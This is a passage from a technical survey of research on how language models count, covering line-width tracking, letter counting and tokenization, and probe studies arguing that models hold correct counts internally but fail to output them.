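| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (all sizes) | 0.363 (6) | 35 | 78.8% |

Most of these models have a smooth, ordered curve like Haiku's. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B also have features that respond to a limited range of counts, and the peaks of the 20 most position-sensitive features cover almost the whole line. But the probes are much less accurate than Haiku's, whose typical error was about 5 characters. T-Tech used only one line width, while Gurnee and colleagues used many, which may explain some of the differences.

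A model can predict line breaks poorly even when a probe can read the count from it. The probe did slightly better on the smaller Pythia model than on the larger one, yet the larger model predicted far more line breaks correctly. The smaller model may be worse at inferring the width or at comparing it with the count. The largest GPT-2, with about 1.5 billion parameters, predicted only 19.7% of line breaks, so size is not the only factor. T-Tech suspects that the training data matters more, especially how much formatted text it contains.

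The percentages don't account for line breaks predicted in the wrong place, because T-Tech checked only the places where a line should end. A model that predicted a line break after every word would score 100%. Todd and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B predicted its first line break too early 33.9% of the time.

Their probes also peaked at layer 5, which supports T-Tech's result for the same model. However, a probe does not necessarily find the directions the model uses. Removing the probes' three directions had little effect on lines of up to 150 characters, unlike removing the three main directions of the average count vectors.

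In the three best models with a measured period in T-Tech's study (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B), the curve would complete a full turn in about 155 characters, which is close to the line width of 150. PCA tends to pick out slow waves that fit the range of the data, so the period may reflect the chosen line width more than anything in the models. When Todd and colleagues extended the counts to 300, the fit of a helix with this period fell from an R² of 0.69 to 0.18. The curve did not make a second turn in those three dimensions, so Llama is not using a clock that repeats every 155 characters.

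The exact shape may not matter much for accuracy. Training Llama so that a linear probe's output matched the true count reduced its average line-breaking error to 7.9 characters, almost as low as the 7.3 reached with the ideal helix.

### When the curve appears in training

All these studies examined finished models. Chaudhari, in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (ICML 2026), instead followed a small transformer as it learned to predict line breaks in synthetic text of one fixed width. The model improved abruptly, and an ordered curve for the character count emerged just as its line-break predictions became accurate.

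Chaudhari removed the count directions at different stages of training. Early on, this had no effect. As the curve formed and approached its final shape, removing them raised the model's loss more and more and made it less likely to predict line breaks. The model had therefore come to depend on the curve.

The abruptness may come from a saddle, a point where the loss is nearly flat in most directions but falls away in a few. Training can stay near such a point for a long time before the loss drops. Chaudhari found that the attention weights changed along only a few directions and that the loss briefly curved downwards in one direction, both signs of an escape from a saddle. Starting with smaller weights delayed the abrupt change.

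The line width was fixed, so the model never had to infer the limit from earlier lines, and the experiment covers only part of what Haiku does. Copies of the Pythia models from many stages of training are public, so researchers could run a similar test on ordinary text.

### How general is the counter?

The best evidence for a general length counter is that two models from different companies compare position and length in the same way, and that one set of heads in Llama 3.1 70B handles both stated and inferred lengths. The counter specifically tracks how much text has passed since a starting point and signals when a known limit is near.

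Models also carry information about the length of their own answers, but this seems to be something looser. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained linear probes to predict how many tokens remained in a response. On school maths problems, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B was off by 37 tokens on average, compared with 70 for always guessing the median. A countdown to a fixed goal can only fall, but in Qwen3 4B this estimate rose by an average of 73 tokens when the model wrote "Wait". (The probe may simply have responded to that word.)

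Probes trained on explicit counting did not carry over to ordinary text. Merzouk and colleagues trained probes on responses in which models counted in writing, either from 0 up to a number or from a number down to 0. In all 22 tests on ordinary questions, these probes did worse than guessing the median. A probe trained on counting down even failed on counting up, perhaps because in a countdown the number just written reveals how much is left. Probes trained on ordinary text beat the median in 29 of 44 tests on other datasets. This failure to transfer from explicit counting gives no support for a shared counter, but it doesn't rule one out, since a probe can rely on features of its training task.

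None of these experiments asked a model a "how many" question. Such a question gives no limit to count down to, and the model has to state the total as a number, which the countdown heads are not known to do. A length counter also includes everything since its starting point, so it cannot by itself count the r's in "strawberry" or the times "apple" occurs among other words. It could be more useful for a list that contains only "apple", where the number of repetitions rises with the list's length. Researchers could test this by asking Llama 3.1 70B for the number of words in such a list, then altering the position information that the countdown heads use and checking whether the stated number changes.

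## Letter counting and the effect of tokenization

Unlike length counting, letter counting depends on which letters each token contains. Researchers disagree about how much of the difficulty this explains. Hou, Hu and Zhang trace letter-counting failures to tokenization in *SubTokenTest*. *CharBench* (2025) found that tokenization had no significant effect on models' scores on character-level tasks, and that other properties correlated more strongly with those scores.

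### How a model can learn the letters in a token

Ordinary text rarely states how a word is spelled, but it contains indirect clues to the spelling. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, trained probes on the embedding vectors of several models to predict whether a token contains a given letter. Half the tokens in each test contained the letter, so guessing would score about 50%. For GPT-J, an open model from 2021, they reported an average score of 93.7.

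Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, dispute that figure. They point out that it matches the earlier paper's result for the letter "z" alone, and they measured 88.0% accuracy over the whole alphabet. Some of that accuracy comes from token length, since longer tokens are more likely to contain any given letter. When they matched the lengths of tokens with and without the letter, accuracy fell to 84.0%, still far above chance, so the embeddings contain a good deal of information about letters.

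To find out where this information comes from, Sato and Sasano trained small language models on altered text. In one version, they gave each token a fixed random spelling, so that "she" always became "wij". This preserves grammar and meaning but breaks their link with spelling. In another, they replaced every letter at random each time, which leaves no meaning. The table gives the probe's accuracy, in percent, for models trained on byte-pair tokens and on whole words.

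| Training text | Byte-pair tokens | Whole words |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 66.7 | 61.2 |
| Fixed random spellings | 53.8 | 50.0 |
| Random letters | 58.2 | 50.0 |

The 58.2% for random letters is surprising. It arises because the tokenizer's merge rules affect which tokens appear next to each other. If the tokenizer merges "b" and "c" early, a token ending in "b" will rarely come before one starting with "c", because the tokenizer would usually have merged the two letters. A model that learns which tokens follow each other therefore learns something about their letters.

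Real text adds spelling rules, which limit the letters that can follow "str" within a word. It also adds links between spelling and grammar. Kaushal and Mahowald give the example of "y", which occurs in about 12% of English words but 85% of adverbs. When Sato and Sasano removed endings such as "-s" and "-ly" from the training text, accuracy for whole words fell from 61.2% to 57.3%.

Models may also learn spelling because the same word can be split into tokens in several ways. In GPT-J's tokenizer, "dictionary" is a single token after a space but "d" and "ictionary" without one, and the misspelling "dicionary" becomes "d", "icion" and "ary". Learning the letters in these tokens would help a model recognise all three as the same word. Kaushal and Mahowald tested this idea with simple word embeddings. When they split 5% of words at random into other valid tokens, the probe's score rose from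 63.2 to 66.0. At 50% it fell to 62.3, probably because the small training text contained too few examples of each version. *StochasTok* reports that random splitting during pretraining also helps language models learn spelling in finer detail.

These probes test only whether a letter is present. To count letters, a model must also have learned how many times each one appears in a token, such as the two r's in "berry". Long tokens are also harder. In Sato and Sasano's small model, the probe was right 80.4% of the time for tokens of up to three letters, but only 62.3% for tokens of seven or more.

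### Spelling a token out

Many models can spell tokens even when a probe cannot recover all the letters from the tokens' embeddings. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) had four open models spell single tokens of at least five letters, given a few examples such as "hello : h e l l o". Llama 3 8B spelled 94.4% of its tokens perfectly, while Amber, which has a much smaller vocabulary, spelled 58.9% perfectly.

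In three of the four models, a probe on the embeddings identified the first letter more than 80% of the time, but its accuracy fell steadily for later letters. The model seems to recover the later letters in its later layers. About 45% of the way through Llama 3 8B, the next letter to be written became much easier to identify with a probe. Some improvement was inevitable, because a model must represent a letter to write it, but the probes show roughly where it happens.

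This may explain why a model can spell a word correctly and still miscount its letters. The model retrieves only one letter at a time when it spells, but it needs information about all the letters at once to answer "how many r's" directly. Spelling also turns each letter into a separate token, which the model can then read like any other.

### When spelling knowledge appears in training

Cosma and colleagues trained small transformers on 19 artificial tasks, 12 of which involved letters, such as deleting every "r" from a sentence or writing each word backwards. None involved counting. The words were random strings of equal length, so the models could not use clues from real spelling or grammar and had to learn each token's letters from the tasks.

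Accuracy on the letter tasks stayed low for a long time and then rose suddenly. The rise came later with larger vocabularies and longer tokens. The table shows the training step at which accuracy rose for four-letter tokens. Some models had an extra module that let each token attend to its own letters.

| Parameters in the main model | 8,192 words, no module | 8,192 words, module | 16,384 words, no module | 16,384 words, module |
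|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | Over 750,000 | 77,000 | Over 750,000 | 110,000 |
| 45 million | 180,000 | 53,000 | 260,000 | 53,000 |
| 150 million | 81,000 | 20,000 | 110,000 | 45,000 |

Cosma and colleagues explain the timing with percolation theory, which describes how a network suddenly becomes connected once it has enough links. Here the links join tokens to their letters. The theory predicts that the number of steps grows with the square root of the vocabulary size times the number of letters per token. Doubling the vocabulary should therefore multiply the steps by about 1.41. Without the module, the actual factors were 1.44 for the 45-million-parameter model and 1.36 for the largest one.

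With the module, the rise came much earlier. The paper describes the timing of the rise as effectively independent of vocabulary size, although in the largest model it still shifted from 20,000 steps to 45,000.

In a further test on Wikipedia sentences, with the tokenizers of GPT-2 and Llama 2, the model without the module never learned which letters its tokens contained. Large models may still be able to learn this. Llama 3 8B was much better at spelling than Amber in Hiraoka and Inui's test, although its vocabulary is four times as large. More or better training can evidently outweigh the disadvantage of a large vocabulary.

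### Changing how a string is split

Changing the tokens while keeping the letters the same tests the hidden-letters explanation more directly. Zhang, Cao and You (2024) did this with random strings of a's and b's in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*. A tokenizer usually merges two to four letters of a plain string such as "abaab" into one token. Putting spaces or commas between the letters splits them into different tokens, though a letter may still share a token with a space. Putting each letter in quotation marks as well gives it its own token.

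The table shows the percentage of strings in which GPT-4o mini, a 2024 OpenAI model, counted the a's correctly. Each figure covers 1,000 strings. In the "steps" columns, the model was instructed to write down a running count before answering.

| Format | 10–20 letters, direct | 10–20, steps | 20–30, direct | 20–30, steps | 30–40, direct | 30–40, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain string | 30.1 | 45.7 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.4 | 2.0 |
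| Spaces | 46.2 | 58.4 | 16.1 | 24.9 | 7.5 | 10.9 |
| Commas and spaces | 56.0 | 55.4 | 19.4 | 38.6 | 10.2 | 28.1 |
| Quotation marks and commas | 50.7 | 96.8 | 15.8 | 81.6 | 7.9 | 56.1 |

When GPT-4o mini wrote out its steps, separating the letters raised its accuracy on strings of 20 to 30 letters from 9.1% to 81.6%. When it answered directly, accuracy rose only from 15.1% to 15.8%. Separating the letters makes them visible to the model, but it still has to count them, and with more than 20 letters it could rarely do that without writing out its steps.

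The errors also fit the hidden-letters explanation. In plain strings of 30 to 40 letters, every wrong answer was too low, as we would expect if the model missed some of the a's in tokens such as "abaa".

However, hidden letters cannot explain all the differences between formats. No token contains more than one letter when the letters are separated by commas or enclosed in quotation marks, yet accuracy for strings of 20 to 30 letters was 38.6% with commas and 81.6% with quotation marks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a letter is easier to recognise when it has a token to itself. The quotation marks also make the string look like a list in a computer program, which may make the model more likely to go through it item by item.

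Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another 2024 model, did best when commas and spaces separated the letters. When it wrote out its steps for strings of 30 to 40 letters, it counted the a's correctly in 50.6% of plain strings, 91.4% of strings with commas and spaces, and 87.3% of strings with quotation marks. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the quotation marks made its written steps too long.

### Separating the letters of real words

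Xu and Ma reached the opposite conclusion after testing models on 500 English words. They separated the letters with dashes, spaces or commas, and in another test gave the models each word as single-letter tokens. Neither change helped consistently, so they rejected tokenization as the cause of the errors.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Xu and Ma did not ask for written reasoning in these tests, and without it GPT-4o mini also gained little on Zhang's longer strings. It did gain about 20 points on strings of 10 to 20 letters, so word length does not fully explain the difference. Familiarity may also matter, because a model has probably learned something about the spelling of common tokens and may lose that advantage when a word is split into single letters. It has little such knowledge to lose with random strings.

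Xu and Ma's scores are also hard to interpret as a measure of counting. The letter to be counted appeared one to four times in each word, averaging 1.22, so the right answer was 1 for at least 78% of the words. A program that always answered "1" would have beaten all eight open models, which scored between 27.2% and 60.8%, and come close to GPT-4o's 82.4%.

Llama 3 8B was wrong on 65.4% of the words, and at least two thirds of those errors must have involved a letter that occurs only once. For example, it counted two a's in "confusable". Its accuracy varied from 22.4% to 55.4% depending on how the researchers worded the question. Rewording the question doesn't change how visible the word's letters are, so much of the error must have another cause. Perhaps asking "how many a's" suggests that there are several.

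Xu and Ma also tested whether models lack experience with individual letters. They gave models film reviews and other short texts written letter by letter, and the models could still tell positive texts from negative ones almost as well as when the texts were written normally. But this task requires a model to assemble visible letters into words, while counting the letters in an ordinary word requires it to break the word into letters. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether a model has learned which letters its tokens contain.

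Written reasoning worked best of the remedies they compared. It brought GPT-4o close to 100% accuracy on all four tasks, which also included finding a substring, counting all the letters in a word and counting the distinct ones. Llama 3 got "confusable" right once it had spelled the word out. Programming models did no better than general ones when answering in words, but they solved the tasks by writing Python code.

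Fine-tuning had narrower benefits: it made Llama 3 better at one kind of question without giving it a general ability to count letters. After the model was trained on 10,000 examples of the letter question, its accuracy on that question rose from 34.6% to 70.4%. But its accuracy at counting distinct letters fell from 57.8% to 35.0%, and at counting all the letters from 74.6% to 64.4%.

### Why repeated letters cause more errors

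Fu and colleagues gave eight models 10,000 words and asked them to list the letters in each word with their counts. GPT-4o made at least one mistake in 17% of the words, and four open models with 7 to 11 billion parameters did so in 63% to 74%. These figures come from the 2024 preprint, which they later revised for a journal as *When do large language models (LLMs) struggle to count letters?* (2026).

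A word was marked wrong if the count for any of its letters was wrong, so these figures overstate how hard it is to count any one letter. If a word has eight different letters and errors are independent, an error rate of 17% per word means about 2% per letter. The prompt may have caused some mistakes, because its example, as printed in the preprint, leaves out the "t" in "strawberry".

Most errors involved letters that occurred more than once. Fu and colleagues measured repetition by subtracting the number of distinct letters from the total, which gives 12 − 8 = 4 for "unbelievable". For Llama 3.1 8B, this number correlated with errors at 0.72, compared with 0.27 for the number of tokens and −0.04 for how common the word is. Models rarely listed letters that weren't in the word. When a letter occurred twice, they made about as many errors whether the two copies were in the same token or in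 different ones. Fu and colleagues conclude that the main problem is counting and that tokenization has only a minor effect.

Comparing words that have two copies of a letter in one token with words that have them in separate tokens is weak evidence for this, because the tokenizer can hide the letters in both cases. The model must have learned either that one token contains two copies or that two tokens contain one each. The number of tokens is also a poor measure of how hidden the letters are, because two effects partly cancel out. Longer words tend to have more tokens, and their letters are harder to count. But among words of the same length, those with more tokens have shorter tokens, whose letters are easier to learn.

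A model may miscount a repeated letter because it lacks information about the letters within a token, not because it adds incorrectly. For example, it may have learned that "berry" contains an "r" but not that it contains two. Fu and colleagues mention this possibility.

The two studies disagree largely because they varied different things. Fu and colleagues kept the tokenization fixed and compared words with more or fewer repeated letters, which clearly showed how repetition affects errors. Zhang and colleagues kept the letters the same and changed the tokens, which is a better test of tokenization. But Zhang's random strings probably exaggerate the effect of tokenization on ordinary words, because the strings' tokens are unfamiliar and the counts are much higher.

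The form of the answer also matters. The models in Fu's study listed every letter in a word, which partly spells it out, so some of the letters were already in their context as they wrote. That may be why they rarely miscounted letters that occurred once, while Xu and Ma's models often did.

### Adding spelling to the embeddings

*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* tests what happens when a model receives the spelling of each token from the start of training. It adds a vector for each of the token's first 16 bytes, which for English text means its first 16 characters. The embedding of a token t becomes

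e(t) = ½ [ w(t) + (b₁ + b₂ + … + b₁₆) / α ]

where w(t) is the usual token vector, the b's are the byte vectors, and α keeps the two parts at a similar size. The method also rotates each byte vector according to its place in the token. Without the rotation, the sum for "berry" would contain the vector for "r" twice, so the embedding would directly include the number of r's.

The researchers trained two models with about 900 million parameters on the same text in the same order, one with these embeddings and one without. They asked 2,450 questions about how often a letter occurs in a word of 4 to 10 letters. The added spelling raised accuracy from 12.6% to 27.4% on these questions, and from 10.3% to 16.2% on naming the letter in a given position. Neither model could write a word backwards.

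This is good evidence that hidden letters cause some of the errors, because information about spelling was the model's only advantage. But it still answered almost three quarters of the counting questions wrong, so access to the letters was not enough for reliable counting. Both models were small and solved only about 1% of school maths problems, so the remaining errors may reflect a general weakness at such questions. A larger model might make better use of the same information.

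The new embeddings also slightly improved prediction of ordinary text, but not all of that gain came from spelling. When the researchers gave each token another token's spelling, prediction was still better than with normal embeddings. They did not report counting scores for this control.

### The strawberry question as a test

The same researchers found the late-2025 errors on altered versions of the strawberry question when they tested ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini on 16 November. Gemini miscounted when the extra "r" was combined with a parenthesis, and the researchers also found errors with other misspelled words and a made-up one. They write that such examples were easy to find, but they chose them from a handful of attempts, so we cannot tell how often the models failed. Developers have since released several generations of models, and these examples do not show how well the newer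 models count.

The evidence that developers trained models on the original question consists of screenshots from 7 January 2026. Screenshots cannot show what was in a model's training data, even if they show it answering suspiciously well. Training on the question would explain why models could answer it but still failed on slightly changed versions, though adding an "r" also makes the task harder because it produces unfamiliar tokens.

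Xu and Ma's fine-tuning results show that such training may transfer poorly to related questions. Newly invented words make a fairer test because no developer can have included their letter counts in the training data.

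## Models that hold the right count and give a wrong answer

A model can have all the information it needs to count and still give the wrong number. Three studies from 2026 attribute many counting errors to this kind of readout failure. In each study, linear probes recovered the right count from the internal vectors of models that answered wrongly. The studies give different accounts of what happens to the count before the model answers, and the probes may have been detecting something other than a count.

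### Letters in a word

Datta and colleagues asked small open models, mainly Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B, questions such as "How many p's are in apple?". Accuracy was close to the 33% that guessing would give, and the answers hardly depended on the word. Qwen almost always answered "1", Gemma also kept to a low number, and Llama spread its answers evenly over the possible counts. Versions with 7 to 9 billion parameters did no better. After training to follow instructions, the models mostly alternated between "1" and "2" instead, and accuracy stayed around 40%.

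The probes did much better. In Qwen, their letter counts were right more than 90% of the time for single tokens in the early layers, and more than 80% of the time at the last token of the word, where the vector has to combine the counts of several tokens if the word is split. Their accuracy stayed below 80% at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, so some of the information seems to get lost between the word and the answer.

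Datta and colleagues then used the logit lens to find which components lowered the probability of the right answer. In Qwen, the second-to-last MLP block lowered it by about 4%, the final attention heads by 9% and the final MLP block by 8%. In Llama, almost all the effect came from the final MLP block, which lowered the probability by about 7.5%. Patching gave only modest further support. One late attention head in Qwen worked against the right answer, with a restoration of about −10% to −15%, but no single head consistently carried the count to the answer.

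These logit lens results come only from questions that the models got wrong. On such questions a wrong answer must have the highest score by the last layer, so part of the effect follows from the choice of questions. Qwen often answers "1", which also suggests a simpler explanation, that the last layers raise the score of the same default answer whatever the count is. Running the test on words where "1" is correct would help to distinguish this from a component that suppresses right answers. A default would raise the score of "1" on those words too, while a suppressing component would lower it.

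### A repeated word

Venkatesh asked five instruction-tuned models how many times "apple" appears in a list and told them to reply with only a number. The table shows their answers for ten apples separated by spaces, ten separated by commas, and nine apples with one "banana" in the middle.

| Model | Ten apples, spaces | Ten apples, commas | Nine apples and a banana, spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 | 8 | 8 |
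| Llama 3.2 3B | 14 | 10 | 8 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10 | 10 | 8 |

Repeated runs gave identical answers, so each cell shows the result of a single prompt. The paper is also inconsistent about Qwen 2.5 1.5B, because it reports elsewhere that no separator corrected that model's count.

The wrong numbers do not follow the length of the list closely. Llama 3.2 1B answers "8" for every length tested from 8 to 15. The 3B model answers "14" from ten words onwards, but its answers rise again in much longer lists and exceed 40 at 35 to 40 words. The answer also depends on the repeated word, as Llama 3.2 1B correctly counted ten copies of "1" or "0".

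To see whether the models represented the right count, Venkatesh trained probes on 13 lists of 3 to 15 identical words. In Llama 3.2 1B, the probes reached an R² above 0.99 in every layer after the embedding. In the 3B model, R² was still 0.93 at the final layer.

According to the logit lens, the MLP block of layer 14 (of 16) in the 1B model changes the top-ranked number from "12" to "8". In the other two failing models, the block that switches to the wrong number is also 85% to 93% of the way through the network. Venkatesh concludes that this block overwrites a correctly encoded count.

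In the 1B model, however, the number that the block replaces is also wrong. It is "12" for all six list lengths tested between 7 and 15, and the block replaces it with another fixed number. In the 3B model, the top-ranked number before the block is "10" for lists of 10, 11 and 12 words, so it is right only for lists of 10.

If the block were hiding the right answer, the model should answer correctly without it. Venkatesh tested this by setting the block's output to zero. In the 3B model, another version of the test replaced the output with its average on lists of different words. The table shows the models' answers.

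| Words in the list | Llama 1B, unchanged | Llama 1B, block set to zero | Llama 3B, block set to zero | Llama 3B, block averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

Removing the block never gave the 1B model a correct answer, and for eight words it turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The block influences the output, but these results don't suggest that it was suppressing a correct answer. The results for the 3B model fit the readout explanation better. With the block averaged, three of the six answers are correct and the other three are off by one, so something close to the count can evidently reach the output when the block doesn't interfere.

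Even in the 3B model, the block is only part of the cause. When Venkatesh changed the question to "How many times does the word 'apple' appear in the following list", the model correctly answered "10". The block still raised the wrong answer's score relative to the right one's by 1.06, compared with 1.75 under the original wording.

### Objects in a passage

Garcia studied questions that require a model to count one kind of object, such as the cats in a passage that also mentions dogs. The main tests used Alibaba's Qwen3 8B and counts from 1 to 9. When the model had to choose one of the nine digits as its next token, it was right 13.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. But from the third layer onwards, a probe could read the count with an R² above 0.99.

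The proposed explanation is that the count lies in a direction at right angles to all the digit rows of the output matrix, which has one row for each token. Changing the count would then not change the digits' scores. Garcia found that the average cosine similarity between the probe directions and the digit rows, ignoring sign, was at most 0.032 in every layer. For comparison, two random directions in this 4,096-dimensional space have a similarity of about 0.012, and a probe for the token that the model was about to write reached 0.115.

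Training may produce this arrangement because most digits in ordinary text do not answer counting questions. Each time the next token is "3", training moves the row for "3" towards the current internal vector, and that "3" is usually part of a date or a numbered list. Retraining the digit rows on sums such as 3 + 4 did not bring them closer to the count direction, but retraining them on counting examples raised the similarity from 0.007 to 0.028.

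To test the explanation, Garcia retrained only the nine digit rows, which hold 36,864 of the model's roughly 8 billion parameters. The table gives the model's percentage accuracy when it could choose only among the digits 1 to 9. The last column shows how often the probe's rounded estimate was right.

| Task | Unmodified model | Nine rows retrained | Rounded probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in a passage | 13.7 | 60.7 | 98.7 |
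| Letters in a word | 49.3 | 98.0 | 96.8 |
| Items in a list | 57.7 | 99.2 | 100 |
| Single-digit sums | 93.3 | 100 | 100 |

When the retrained model could write freely, its accuracy on objects was 0%, because no digit appeared among its first eight tokens. It tended to begin with phrases such as "Let's see, I need to count". Other tokens tend to outscore the digits, partly because the digits' rows are shorter than most. In a separate test, making the digit rows of the original model two to three times longer raised accuracy with the full vocabulary from 0% to 26.5%. That matched its accuracy with only digits allowed, so the longer rows stopped other tokens from outscoring the digits but did not help the model choose the right digit.

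Adapting the attention heads with LoRA instead added 7.67 million trainable parameters and gave 83.1% accuracy in free generation, averaged over a mixture of objects, letters and sums. Garcia expected attention to be the best place for such a repair, but on objects alone, adapting the MLP blocks gave 96.0% and adapting attention gave 63.5%. He attributes the MLP result to a general gain in capacity, because the right digit still ranked only 3,384th under the logit lens. Alternatively, either kind of training may teach the model to count better, in which case neither success shows where the original fault lay.

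### How badly does the unmodified model count?

The size of the failure in Qwen3 8B depends heavily on how Garcia measured it. The table shows the unmodified model's accuracy on short, artificial passages about objects.

| How the answer was scored | Accuracy, in percent |
|---|---|
| Free text of up to 15 tokens | 0.1 |
| Highest-scoring digit as the next token, plain prompt | 11.3 |
| Highest-scoring digit as the next token, chat format | 13.7 |
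| First number in up to 8 tokens, 2,000 prompts | 25.5 |
| First number in up to 8 tokens, 300 prompts | 38.8 |

The lowest score is weak evidence about counting, because the model had started to reason in writing and the test ended before it reached an answer. On more natural passages, such as recipes and news items, the model was right 88.7% of the time.

On the natural passages, the similarity between the count direction and the digit rows was 0.015, as low as on the artificial ones, yet the model usually gave the right answer. Near-orthogonality alone therefore can't explain the model's wrong answers.

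A small similarity can be enough for a correct answer. Suppose the internal vector holds the count c along one direction, and the digit j gets the score

jc − j²/2

The digit nearest to c then gets the highest score. For c = 6, the digits "5", "6" and "7" score 17.5, 18 and 17.5. This only requires each digit's row to contain a slightly different amount of the count direction, and an average similarity does not measure those differences.

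The probes also suggest that the model represents the count differently in different kinds of passage. The directions for natural and artificial passages had a similarity of only 0.114. Digit rows trained on natural passages scored 18.0% on artificial ones, where the original rows scored 20.7%.

### Suppression, overwriting or misalignment?

Datta and colleagues propose suppression, Venkatesh proposes overwriting and Garcia proposes misalignment. Overwriting is the most specific, since it concerns one MLP block and one kind of list. In suppression, several late components produce the effect. Under misalignment, no component needs to act against the right answer, because the count never had much influence on the digits' scores.

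The logit lens can help distinguish suppression from misalignment. If late layers suppress the right answer, it should rank higher in the middle of the network than at the end. If the count is misaligned, the right answer should rank low throughout, because the logit lens uses the same digit rows as the final output. In Qwen3 8B, the right digit ranked first in 41.6% of cases at the best layer and 38.6% at the last. The late layers therefore lower this model's accuracy by about three percentage points, so most of its errors need another explanation.

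The accounts can also be combined. Qwen 2.5's "1" and Llama's "8" both look like default answers that late MLP blocks supply almost regardless of the input. If the count has only a weak effect on the digits' scores, even a mild default will determine the answer. No study has tested this combination on a single model and task.

Two further studies each support one side. *The Unembedding Bottleneck* (Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues, 2026) also found that the digit outputs were at right angles to the directions that carry the count. A small, probe-guided correction to the output matrix raised single-digit counting accuracy by up to 80% across six models. *Count Me If You Can* (Bai and Mehrotra, 2026) found that weakening late MLP blocks in two models with about 30 billion parameters raised accuracy on high counts by up to 20% without reducing it on low counts.

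Bai and Mehrotra also found that the average vectors for neighbouring high counts were three to six times closer together than those for low counts. A probe may still separate such vectors, but the model's own output step has less room for error. Some failures at high counts may therefore start before readout, because the vectors for neighbouring counts are already hard to tell apart.

### Is the probe reading the count?

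In a list that contains only "apple", the number of apples is also the length of the list, and it is closely tied to the position of the last token in the prompt. A transformer needs position information for many purposes, so a probe could predict the count perfectly from a vector that records only how much text the model has read. All of Venkatesh's probe results have this problem. The second set of lists contained different words, but the question there was how many words the list had, so the count was still the length of the list.

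Venkatesh reports that the count was not readable at the embedding layer, where R² was −0.17. This doesn't rule out length either. The probe reads the last token of the prompt, which is the same token every time and has the same embedding every time. With nothing to go on, the probe can only guess the average of the 12 lists it was trained on, which misses the 13th by 13/12 of its distance from the overall average. That gives

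R² = 1 − (13/12)² = −0.17

which is the reported value. The later layers then add information about the preceding text, and that could be the number of apples, the length or both.

Garcia's passages are more varied, but the probe also recovers the count suspiciously early there, with an R² between 0.96 and 0.98 at layer 0, after at most one round of attention. Picking out the cats and adding them up would normally take more processing, so the probe may rely on a simpler cue, such as the number of tokens of a certain kind.

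If the counts from 1 to 9 are equally common, an R² of 0.96 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.5, so rounding would give the right count only about two thirds of the time. When Garcia used the layer 0 estimate to choose the digit, accuracy was indeed 65.6%. With estimates from the third layer onwards it was 100%, which he takes as evidence that the probes read a genuine internal representation. The improvement shows that the early layers sharpen some quantity, but that quantity could be either the count or something that rises with it.

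Datta and colleagues' letter counts depend less directly on length, but longer words tend to contain more copies of any given letter. Matching tokens for length only slightly lowered the accuracy of Sato and Sasano's letter probes, so length probably explains only part of the result. A more important difference may be that each of Datta and colleagues' probes is for one fixed letter, whereas the model has to identify the letter from the question. Because a probe skips this step, it can succeed where the model fails.

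### Control tasks and mixed lists

A probe can also succeed by memorising its training examples. Control tasks test for this by giving each word a random label, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains. If the probe learns the random labels almost as well as the real ones, its success on the real ones is weak evidence that the model encodes them.

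Datta and colleagues did not use control tasks and argue that they did not need them, because they tested their probes only on new words. This is a good answer to the concern that the probes memorised words, but the probes could still be relying on word length, because a rule such as "longer words have more e's" also works on new words.

Garcia ran a similar control by shuffling the counts among the prompts before training the probe, and R² fell from 0.990 to −0.042. But shuffling also breaks the link between the counts and text length, so a probe that detected only length would have failed too.

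Mixed lists can show whether a probe reads the length of a list or the number of times one word appears in it. If a list has 12 words and 7 of them are "apple", a probe trained on pure lists that gives about 12 is reading length, and one that gives about 7 is reading the number of apples. Researchers can also train one probe for each quantity and check whether the two directions differ. Varying the words does not separate the quantities by itself. Ait Hou and colleagues obtained accurate probe readings on lists of common words, but each word was a single token, so the count could still be inferred from the length.

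Venkatesh's banana prompt is a mixed list, but the probes were not trained on mixed lists. Qwen 2.5 3B answered "10" for nine apples and a banana, which is the length of the list. It doesn't always give the length, though, because it answered "0" for ten bananas, and its answer also changed when two of the ten words were bananas. Perhaps it starts from the length and corrects it only when the difference is obvious.

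Another check is to test a probe on counts it has never seen, as *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) did with six models. On lists short enough for the models to count reliably, the best probe gave the exact count more often than the model's answers did in three models (by 19 to 38 percentage points) and about as often in the other three. On longer lists, no probe gave the exact count more than 11% of the time, and the models' answers were exact more often than the probes. The early layers still held rough information about list length. Readout failure could explain some errors on short lists in those models, but on long lists they had no exact count to read out.

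### Does the model use what the probe reads?

Even when a probe really decodes the count, the rest of the network may not use that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes such information as left over from earlier processing. For example, a model might represent the number of apples because this helps it predict whether another "apple" comes next, but have no connection from that representation to the digits it outputs.

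A probe can read a count from vectors that the model doesn't use to answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this in vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the vectors for the parts of the image that contained the objects, but replacing those vectors didn't affect the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the vectors for the same parts changed the answer, even though probes found little information about the count in them. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar difference between what a probe reads and what the model uses, for a probe that detects true statements in Gemma 2 9B. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of the model's outputs, while removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%.

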